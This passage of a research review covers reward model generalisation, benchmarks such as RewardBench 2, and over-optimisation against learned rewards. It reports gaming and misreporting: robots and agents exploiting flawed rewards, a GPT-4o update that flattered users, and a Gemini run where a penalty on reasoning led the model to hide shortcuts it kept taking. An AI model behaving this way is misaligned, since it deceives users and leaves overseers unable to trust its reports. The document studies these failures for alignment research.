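Description length is a very weak baseline, so the team also used tables from 20 language models. These tables' correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Learners with more human-like tables generally did better on new actions for nine of the ten values: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, social status, popularity and enjoyability. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another. Results also improved when the team gradually adjusted the models' tables towards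 the human one, which is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different models.

These tables had a less uniform effect on safety. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices scored just under 50, and that severely bad choices became rarer. In simulations, a sufficiently distorted table was worse than no table.

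The human table required 28,000 judgements. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, and 200 people made 140 judgements each. Scoring all 50 actions for one value took only 1,000 ratings, so labelling the actions directly is better for anyone interested in a single value. But the same table served for all ten values and could serve for new users with different views. The number of pairs grows quickly as actions are added, and 1,000 actions would form 499,500 pairs.

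Large language models may not need such a table for cases this simple. When nine of them played the same game from the written descriptions, none averaged more than three immoral choices. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences and moral reasoning, and suggest a harder task would be a better test.

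## Tests of reward models on new kinds of case

A reward model that has learned what helpfulness or cruelty is should recognise it in cases unlike its training examples. The easiest test uses held-out pairs from the training dataset. Researchers can make the test harder by using new prompts, rewording the answers, switching to another dataset meant to capture the same value, or asking for preferences unlike those behind the training labels. Each change removes some spurious features the model could have relied on.

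### Pairwise accuracy and what it hides

Most of these tests report pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

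A model that gives every answer the same score therefore gets 50%, the same as guessing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still fail systematically on some kinds of prompt or for a minority of labellers. If 5% of the test pairs depend on recognising cruelty, a model that is right about 90% of the other pairs but only 40% of the cruelty pairs has an accuracy of 87.5%. A model that is right about 87% of the others and 95% of the cruelty pairs has an accuracy of 87.4%. Overall accuracy would not show that only the second model can recognise cruelty.

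Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake, so a model that scores a cruel answer slightly above a better one loses as much accuracy as a model that scores it far above. As the Moral Machine results showed, even a perfect model cannot reach 100% accuracy when the people supplying the labels disagree.

### New prompts in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts in six domains and checked that the prompts did not overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models. In five of the domains, a reward model has to pick the one right answer of four. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

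One leading model, INF-ORM, scored 95.0% on the first RewardBench, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), but 76.5% on RewardBench 2. The second test's use of four answers per question can explain only part of this drop. A model that rates any given wrong answer above the right one 5% of the time would do so for at least one of three wrong answers at most 15% of the time, so it would still score at least 85%. The rest of the drop must come from harder or less familiar material. Some scores on the first test may also have been too high. The developers of Skywork's training data, which many reward models use, later removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with that test's prompts.

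The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1%, from a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%, and newer language models may well do better. The scores vary widely by domain:

| Domain | What the reward model has to notice | Skywork-Reward-V2 | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Invented facts and other errors | 84.6% | 74.1% |
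| Precise instructions | Whether the answer obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% | 41.9% |
| Maths | Wrong solutions | 77.6% | 69.9% |
| Safety | When to decline a request | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Focus | Answers that wander off the question | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Ties | Equally good answers | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Safety is the domain closest to a value concept, and both models did very well on it. They lost most of their points on checking facts, solutions and letters, which requires knowledge and care more than a grasp of values. However, the safety questions are a fairly easy test of values. Malik and colleagues were cautious in areas where users might disagree about what a model should do. In each item, the right answer declines the request in some way, while the three wrong ones comply. A model that rewarded every refusal would therefore do well even if it couldn't tell which requests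 are harmful.

Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models to compare the effects of labels and base models. Maths scores depended mostly on the base model, while Skywork's preference data particularly helped with safety and focus. This suggests that labels help a reward model judge when a refusal is appropriate more than they help it check a calculation.

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark's average score correlated strongly (0.87) with results on other tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The score was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

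Any fixed test covers only the cases its designers thought of. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead searches a large pool of prompts for those on which reward models disagree most. This method ranks the models quite differently from the standard tests, so a model's high rank on a standard test may partly reflect which cases that test contains.

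### Reworded answers

Developers can get a score from a language model in two ways. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with a small scoring layer on top. An implicit reward model has no such layer, and its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the answer's words:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ after training on preference labels, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability before, and $\beta$ is a constant. If training doubles an answer's probability, the answer's score is β log 2, or about 0.69β. This score is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

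Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same labels and the same loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers always expressed agreement. Both types learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time.

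Suppose a model is trained on one-word answers, and the labels prefer "Yes" to "No". Training raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", but it changes the probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" by the same factor, because neither word occurs in the labelled answers. Their scores therefore stay equal, and the model can rank them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove this assuming that the network's internal representations stay fixed during training.

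With longer answers, the result can be worse than guessing. Training makes each word of a preferred answer more likely and the words that could most easily replace it less likely. A paraphrase often uses those replacements, so its score may fall even though it means the same thing.

In an explicit model with fixed representations, a training pair changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

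$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $h$ is the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the network. Suppose the chosen answer is at (1, 0), the rejected one at (0, 1) and a paraphrase of the chosen one at (0.9, 0.2). The product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the paraphrase's score rises as well. This works only because the base model already represents "Sure" as similar to "Yes". The labels say which direction is better, and pretraining determines which other answers lie in that direction.

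The difference was smaller in more realistic tests. Razin and colleagues trained six pairs of models on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference labels that come from GPT-4's ratings:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Even the explicit models lost almost nine points when only the wording or language changed. The implicit models did better than the explicit ones on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Implicit models therefore handle new wording worse than explicit models do, but this isn't true of every kind of new case.

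Some researchers had also suggested that implicit models are weak because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time in new networks but produced none, so learning to recognise good answers did not depend on learning to write them.

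### Other datasets for the same value

Changing the dataset is a harder test because the prompts, answer style and labellers' instructions all change at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Their helpfulness datasets were Anthropic Helpful (people chose between two replies), HelpSteer3 (several people graded each preference) and UltraFeedback. Their harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

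They were studying weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. It is a small-scale version of a problem that people may face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The procedure for each dataset was:

1. Train a small "teacher" on half of the dataset's own labels.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, giving a probability for each preference.
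3. Train a larger "student" on the teacher's labels.
4. Test teacher and student on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and on the two other datasets for the same value.

The team did this with Meta's Llama models (a teacher with 1 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen models (1.7 and 8 billion). They measured the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, both on the original dataset and on another dataset. The net transfer score is the difference on the other dataset minus any accuracy the student lost relative to the teacher on the original one. With one method, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but did 15.67 points worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3, so its net score was −5.72.

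These measures can make a poor model look successful. An ordinary Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gained almost as much on Anthropic Helpful (1.5 points) as on HelpSteer3 (1.7 points), but its accuracy was only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 75.7% on HelpSteer3. Its teacher had scored 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Always choosing the longer reply would probably have worked better than this student, because the longer reply is the preferred one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful comparisons.

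The students learned from a weaker model's labels, so their failures are not direct evidence about learning from people. Fortunately, Le and colleagues also trained the larger models on the datasets' own labels. For Llama, the results on helpfulness were:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
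| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The results on harmlessness were:

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Models were usually less accurate on a dataset they had not been trained on, but nearly always stayed well above chance. On average, a model trained on one dataset's own labels scored 5.2 points lower on a second dataset than a model trained on that second dataset. Ordinary students, which were trained on the teacher's labels instead, scored only another 1.2 points lower. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset, and better labels of the same kind would not have removed it.

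Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls the model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. They tried to limit this with a method called representation anchoring, which keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{preference loss} + \lambda \times \text{average squared change in the replies' representations}$$

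With the penalty weight λ set to 0.0001, the accuracy of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself also rose, from 75.7% to 77.6%. A penalty a hundred times larger helped less, presumably because it limited how much the student could learn from the labels. Simpler constraints, such as stopping training early, improved accuracy less overall.

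Anchoring did not always work. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring and 59.4% without it. Across all settings, anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

The improvement is some evidence that pretraining had given the models a broader notion of helpfulness than a single dataset conveys, and that training on the dataset partly overwrote it. Le and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause of failure. HelpSteer3's preferred replies are about seven times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and how their labellers judged replies. The experiment does not separate these factors.

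### Preferences unlike those in training

A reply can be helpful to one person and useless to another, so a reward model that has learned the concept of helpfulness well should score replies according to what the user needs. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a request to suit each answer. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each request also had two paraphrases.

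The best reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer out of four 49.2% of the time. A version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters did only slightly better when prompted to rank the four answers, scoring 49.3%, the best result of any model.

Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and the large Qwen model 16%. When a request is paraphrased, someone who understood what the user wanted might occasionally swap two poor answers, but would rarely change the whole order. The results also fit Razin and colleagues' findings on explicit and implicit scores. Of two Tulu 3 models, the one with a separate scoring layer ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the one trained with DPO ranked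 55.4%.

The test shows that reward models often miss a preference even when the user has described the situation. It provides little evidence about values such as honesty or cruelty, because the four answers differ in style and the team removed incorrect solutions and refusals. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored requests, though a person checked a fifth of the tasks.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) sets a harder task still, predicting what particular users would prefer. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76% in any of the areas covered, such as art and entertainment or society and culture. The benchmark's own reference method was nearly perfect, so the low scores do not mean the questions lacked answers. Larger models did not always do better here either. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version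 in all three areas.

### Which features drive a score

Accuracy shows whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but not why. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated how much a reward model's score depends on particular features. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag every dialogue in a set of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the scores with a regression:

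$$\text{score} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k + \text{error}$$

Each $f_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ allows for differences between prompts. The coefficient $\beta_k$, called the feature imprint, is the average difference in score between texts with and without feature $k$ when the other tagged features are the same.

The team compared two versions of an open-source reward model, from before and after training on Anthropic's pairs. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the later model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the labels therefore did more than teach the model to reward good writing, and it made the model depend less on eloquence, which the developers hadn't meant to teach.

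The reward model still depended somewhat on tone. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and kept those whose tags for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made a preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would now rank the pair wrongly rose by 13%.

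A feature imprint is a correlation between the reward model's scores and GPT-4 Turbo's tags, so it cannot show that the model uses the concept of harmlessness. The scores could instead depend on a spurious feature that was not tagged. The tags for some features also changed when the team used a different language model to assign them.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained probes to predict qualities of an answer from the model's internal representation of it. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that quality in an accessible form.

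The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the test, compared with 75.2% for the baseline Llama model. The largest difference was on harmlessness, 90.9% against 80.4%. The paper is unclear about whether the baseline had already been trained on preference data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the labels. No reward model was among the best on all six qualities.

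Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes put nearly every answer in the more common category. The harmlessness scores are more informative because they ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored lowest, while a Llama 2 chat model of the same size scored 78.1%. Training on preferences may have made information about harm harder to find in UltraRM, as Le and colleagues suspected of their students, although the two models differ in other ways too.

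A reward model could represent an answer's harmfulness clearly and still base its score on length, so a successful probe does not show that the reward depends on what the probe detects. Huo and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. Across ten reward models they trained, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the quality of the language models trained on the reward models' scores.

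### Missing the concept or meeting a different standard

A reward model may score poorly on a new dataset because the new labellers were careless or meant something different by "helpful" than the original labellers did. Suppose two groups of labellers would agree on 75% of the pairs in a dataset. A model that had learned the first group's standard perfectly would score 75% against the second group's labels and would appear to have failed to generalise.

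*SEAL* offers evidence that some human labels are doubtful. Even after training on Anthropic's pairs, the reward model ranked 26% of them against the human label. It had ranked about two thirds of these the same way before training. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked against it both times, compared with 86% of those ranked in line with it both times. GPT-4 Turbo also tagged the two answers as equally good in 73% of all the pairs, and the team's own reading confirmed that the answers in many pairs were hard to tell apart.

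Revel and colleagues conclude that confusion in the dataset partly explains the errors. But two language models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake. If the labellers had noticed a subtle insult that both models missed, the figures would look the same.

A reward model's score on a new dataset is somewhat easier to interpret when compared with the score of a model trained on that dataset. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored only 72.6%. Noise in the labels therefore probably accounts for much of the first model's shortfall from 100%. The 11.6-point gap between the two models could still be due to a difference in standards, because the second model could learn what those particular labellers wanted.

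The results on harmlessness are easier to interpret. Llama models trained on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did, and the same was true of Qwen. This would be very unlikely if PKU-SafeRLHF's labellers had a very different idea of harm. Yet the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only 81.2% on RAIL, compared with 91.1% for the one trained on RAIL. PKU-SafeRLHF's examples were probably too narrow or too noisy to teach a standard that its labellers largely shared with the others.

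A more direct test would have both groups of labellers judge the same new pairs. If the groups agreed but the model's verdicts did not match theirs, differing standards could not explain the failure. If the groups disagreed, researchers would need to know why before calling either group's verdicts correct. Two people may share a concept of cruelty but know different facts about a case, or they may know the same facts but disagree about what counts as cruel.

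## Evidence from optimising against a learned reward

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 test a reward model on cases chosen in advance. Optimisation is a harder test because the system in training tends to find new cases where the score doesn't match the intended concept.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. The learned score is 60% how acceptable a reply really is and 40% a spurious feature. Suppose the system starts by giving reply C only 1% of the time:

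| Reply | Share at the start | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst reply but has the highest score. In random pairs of different replies, the higher-scoring reply would still be the better one 96% of the time, because C rarely appears.

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting system, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Average acceptability is 0.75 at the start. With λ at 0.1, the system mostly gives A and the average rises to 0.83. With λ at 0.005, it gives C about half the time and the average falls to 0.64. With λ at 0.002, it almost always gives C and the average falls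 to 0.40.

Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error cannot rule out such failures, but experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

### Smiling faces with captions

The simplest failures start with labels that fit two concepts at once. Stuart Armstrong describes one in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A system learns from pictures of people, where every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written across it and every other picture has the word "sad". The labels fit "this person is smiling" and "the caption is 'happy'" equally well. If the system later becomes able to edit captions, it can get its reward by writing "happy" on pictures of miserable people.

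Armstrong calls this model splintering, which happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, and a goal based on them stops making sense. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that practically every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, so almost any of them could splinter. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Selecting for a high measurement means selecting partly for the real goal and partly for the difference between the measurement and the goal.

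Armstrong's proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, in which the system would detect that its labels fit several concepts, work out what each implies in the new situation, and ask which one people meant. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses the faces as a test. In the labelled pictures, expression and caption always match, while the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for captions. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single smiling face marked "sad".

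Armstrong admits that using exactly two classifiers reflects a human judgement about which features matter. In his example, pictures show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could sort the pictures by any single curve in either digit, and hundreds of such features fit the labels. He argues that unlabelled data can show which features are worth separating. If the system later sees many pictures with a 0 above a 1, it should separate top from bottom. The unlabelled pictures supply knowledge that the labels lack, though they can't show which feature people care about.

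### What became of concept extrapolation

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried the idea in a video game where a character runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so the reward fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". They then put the coin in random places. The agent trained on the game's true reward rather than a reward model, but the ambiguity is the same as in the faces.

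An ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels, little better than the 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. The agent sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin in view behind it. The team's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), used unlabelled images from 50 new levels to produce two candidate rewards, which matched the two goals. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards got the coin 65.4% of the time. This rose to 71.7% when a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the correct reward.

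The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The ACE agent had also practised in the new kind of level, using its own guess at the reward, while the ordinary agent had not. Still, one answer from a person added about six percentage points, which is a lot for a single label.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in more detail. ACE trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled data, and trains them to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled cases where they already disagree most. On pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matched the bird, ACE identified the bird correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. For the combination of bird and background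 with the lowest accuracy, the figures were 70.9% and 51.1%.

Daniels and colleagues write that when two concepts always occur together in the labelled data, the right generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified", and a few labels from the new situation are needed to determine it. A developer must also estimate how often one concept occurs without the other in the unlabelled data, and ACE works badly if the estimate is too high. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, which examined two similar methods, also found them very sensitive to the data. The classifiers can even learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

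None of these tests involved a value concept. Armstrong said in the interview that he strongly believed a system with a good model of the world could learn what human happiness is from a few examples, because "actual humans being happy" is one of the simpler explanations of the data. He said he had not proved this. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) was still arguing for a small research team to work on the problem.

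### High learned reward, poor true reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed what happens when a robot optimises a reward learned from ambiguous comparisons. Their reward models were small networks without pretraining, so the figures provide little evidence about current language models. But because the team had written the true rewards and used them to generate the labels, they could see exactly what the networks had got wrong.

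The three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. The team then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one. In each pair of figures below, the robot trained on the learned reward comes first:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
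|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The robots were good at earning the learned reward. In every task, the reward model scored the bad behaviour well above the good behaviour, so the problem was in the reward model, not in the training that followed.

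In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The training data contained a slight correlation between speed and reward, so a tiny error in the learned reward became an enormous score when the arm spun far faster than anything in that data. In the feeding task, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training data. "Further back is better" therefore fitted the comparisons about as well as "closer to the mouth is better", and the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

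The Reacher network's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. As the team removed these irrelevant features, the robot's performance improved almost in proportion. Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, because the network had misused a relevant one, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. For scratching, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant features all failed, but it helped to add an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

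Both successful repairs relied on hand-chosen features. One required someone to know that joint speeds don't matter, and the other required someone to supply "scratched" as a ready-made feature, much as Guarini had supplied "self-defence". Higher test accuracy could not replace this knowledge. When the team added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In a preliminary test, penalising the robot for straying from the training data made things worse, apparently because the penalty gave it something else to exploit.

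### Curves for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a learned reward before the results get worse. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised language models against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

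The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. The team plotted the gold score against the distance from the starting model, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, one takes the replies of the optimised system, works out how many times as likely each reply is now as it was at the start, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The distance d is the square root of the result. The gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

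$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the amount of data, and their values differ between the two formulas.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 1,000 candidates this is 5.91, so d, its square root, is 2.43. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score is then 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or 0.95. The score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 147 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, about 400 times as many, the replies are worse and the score drops to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted their results at 60,000.

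Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

If a learned score were just the true score plus well-behaved random noise, optimising it would raise the true score by less than the learned score suggested, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the true score mainly to replies unlike any in the training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary replies that longer is better, for example, and keep rewarding length well after it has stopped being useful.

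The gold model is in one respect a poor stand-in for people, because it was a network from the same family as the models learning from it and its labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment omits another source of over-optimisation, the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### What later work changed

The same pattern appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

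Written criteria don't prevent the true score from falling as the training score rises either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, scoring its answers against a list of criteria. On a different set of medical questions, the model's true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its score on the criteria climbed to 72%. With science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

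But the rise and fall is no longer thought to be universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that, like best-of-n, optimise replies at the time of use. Depending on the conditions, the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on where the reward model's errors are. For example, a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so no amount of optimisation will do any harm. An imperfect reward model can therefore be safe to optimise against, provided its errors don't favour the replies that optimisation makes more common.

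### Flattery and hidden shortcuts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and released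 the update.

The episode is good evidence that ratings, tests and a trial with users can all look fine while a model gets worse in a way that matters. It may also be an example of Gao's curve in a real product, with ratings as the learned score and users' interests as the true one. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data, and OpenAI thought that several changes that looked good separately might have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the ratings, so the episode is weak evidence about how much of the damage they did.

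It also doesn't show that the model failed to learn what the ratings contained. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them, a reward model that favours flattery has learned its labels correctly. As with the confident wrong answer, the labeller's choice reflects something other than what the labeller values.

Google described a case with a clearer cause in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in mentions made the model look better behaved than it was. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

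Before the penalty was introduced, a mention of a shortcut was a good sign that the model was taking one. The penalty applied to the mention, so the model could avoid it by leaving out the mention and still taking the shortcut. Armstrong's system could similarly change the caption without making anyone happier. The model need not have been trying to hide anything, since training makes any penalised text less likely. This is only one run, and it is more about what was penalised than about whether a model had learned the concept of a shortcut from examples.

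Cases like these are most useful for showing that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory. To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers need experiments like Tien's, in which they can change one thing and know the true reward.

### Whether fresh labels repair the damage

Developers can fairly reply that many of these experiments collected all the labels before optimisation, and that labelling can instead continue throughout. If people keep labelling what the system currently does, they will see the spinning arm and mark it down. In 2017, Christiano's team found that a Pong program volleyed endlessly when all its labels had been collected at the start.

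Other experiments support the reply. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment with more varied training levels. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect a little variety to be enough for a concept with a real pattern, although a coin is a much easier concept than cruelty.

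Choosing the comparisons well also helps. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds, including one in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In the training data the agent usually stops at the goal, so a reward model can mistake still water for success. Their method selected for comparison whichever piece of behaviour would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In a version with lava in the way, the agent's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of comparisons. The main difference was that fewer runs learned to reward the wrong thing. Each method had only five runs, so the statistical evidence is modest.

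Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much repeated labelling could achieve. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

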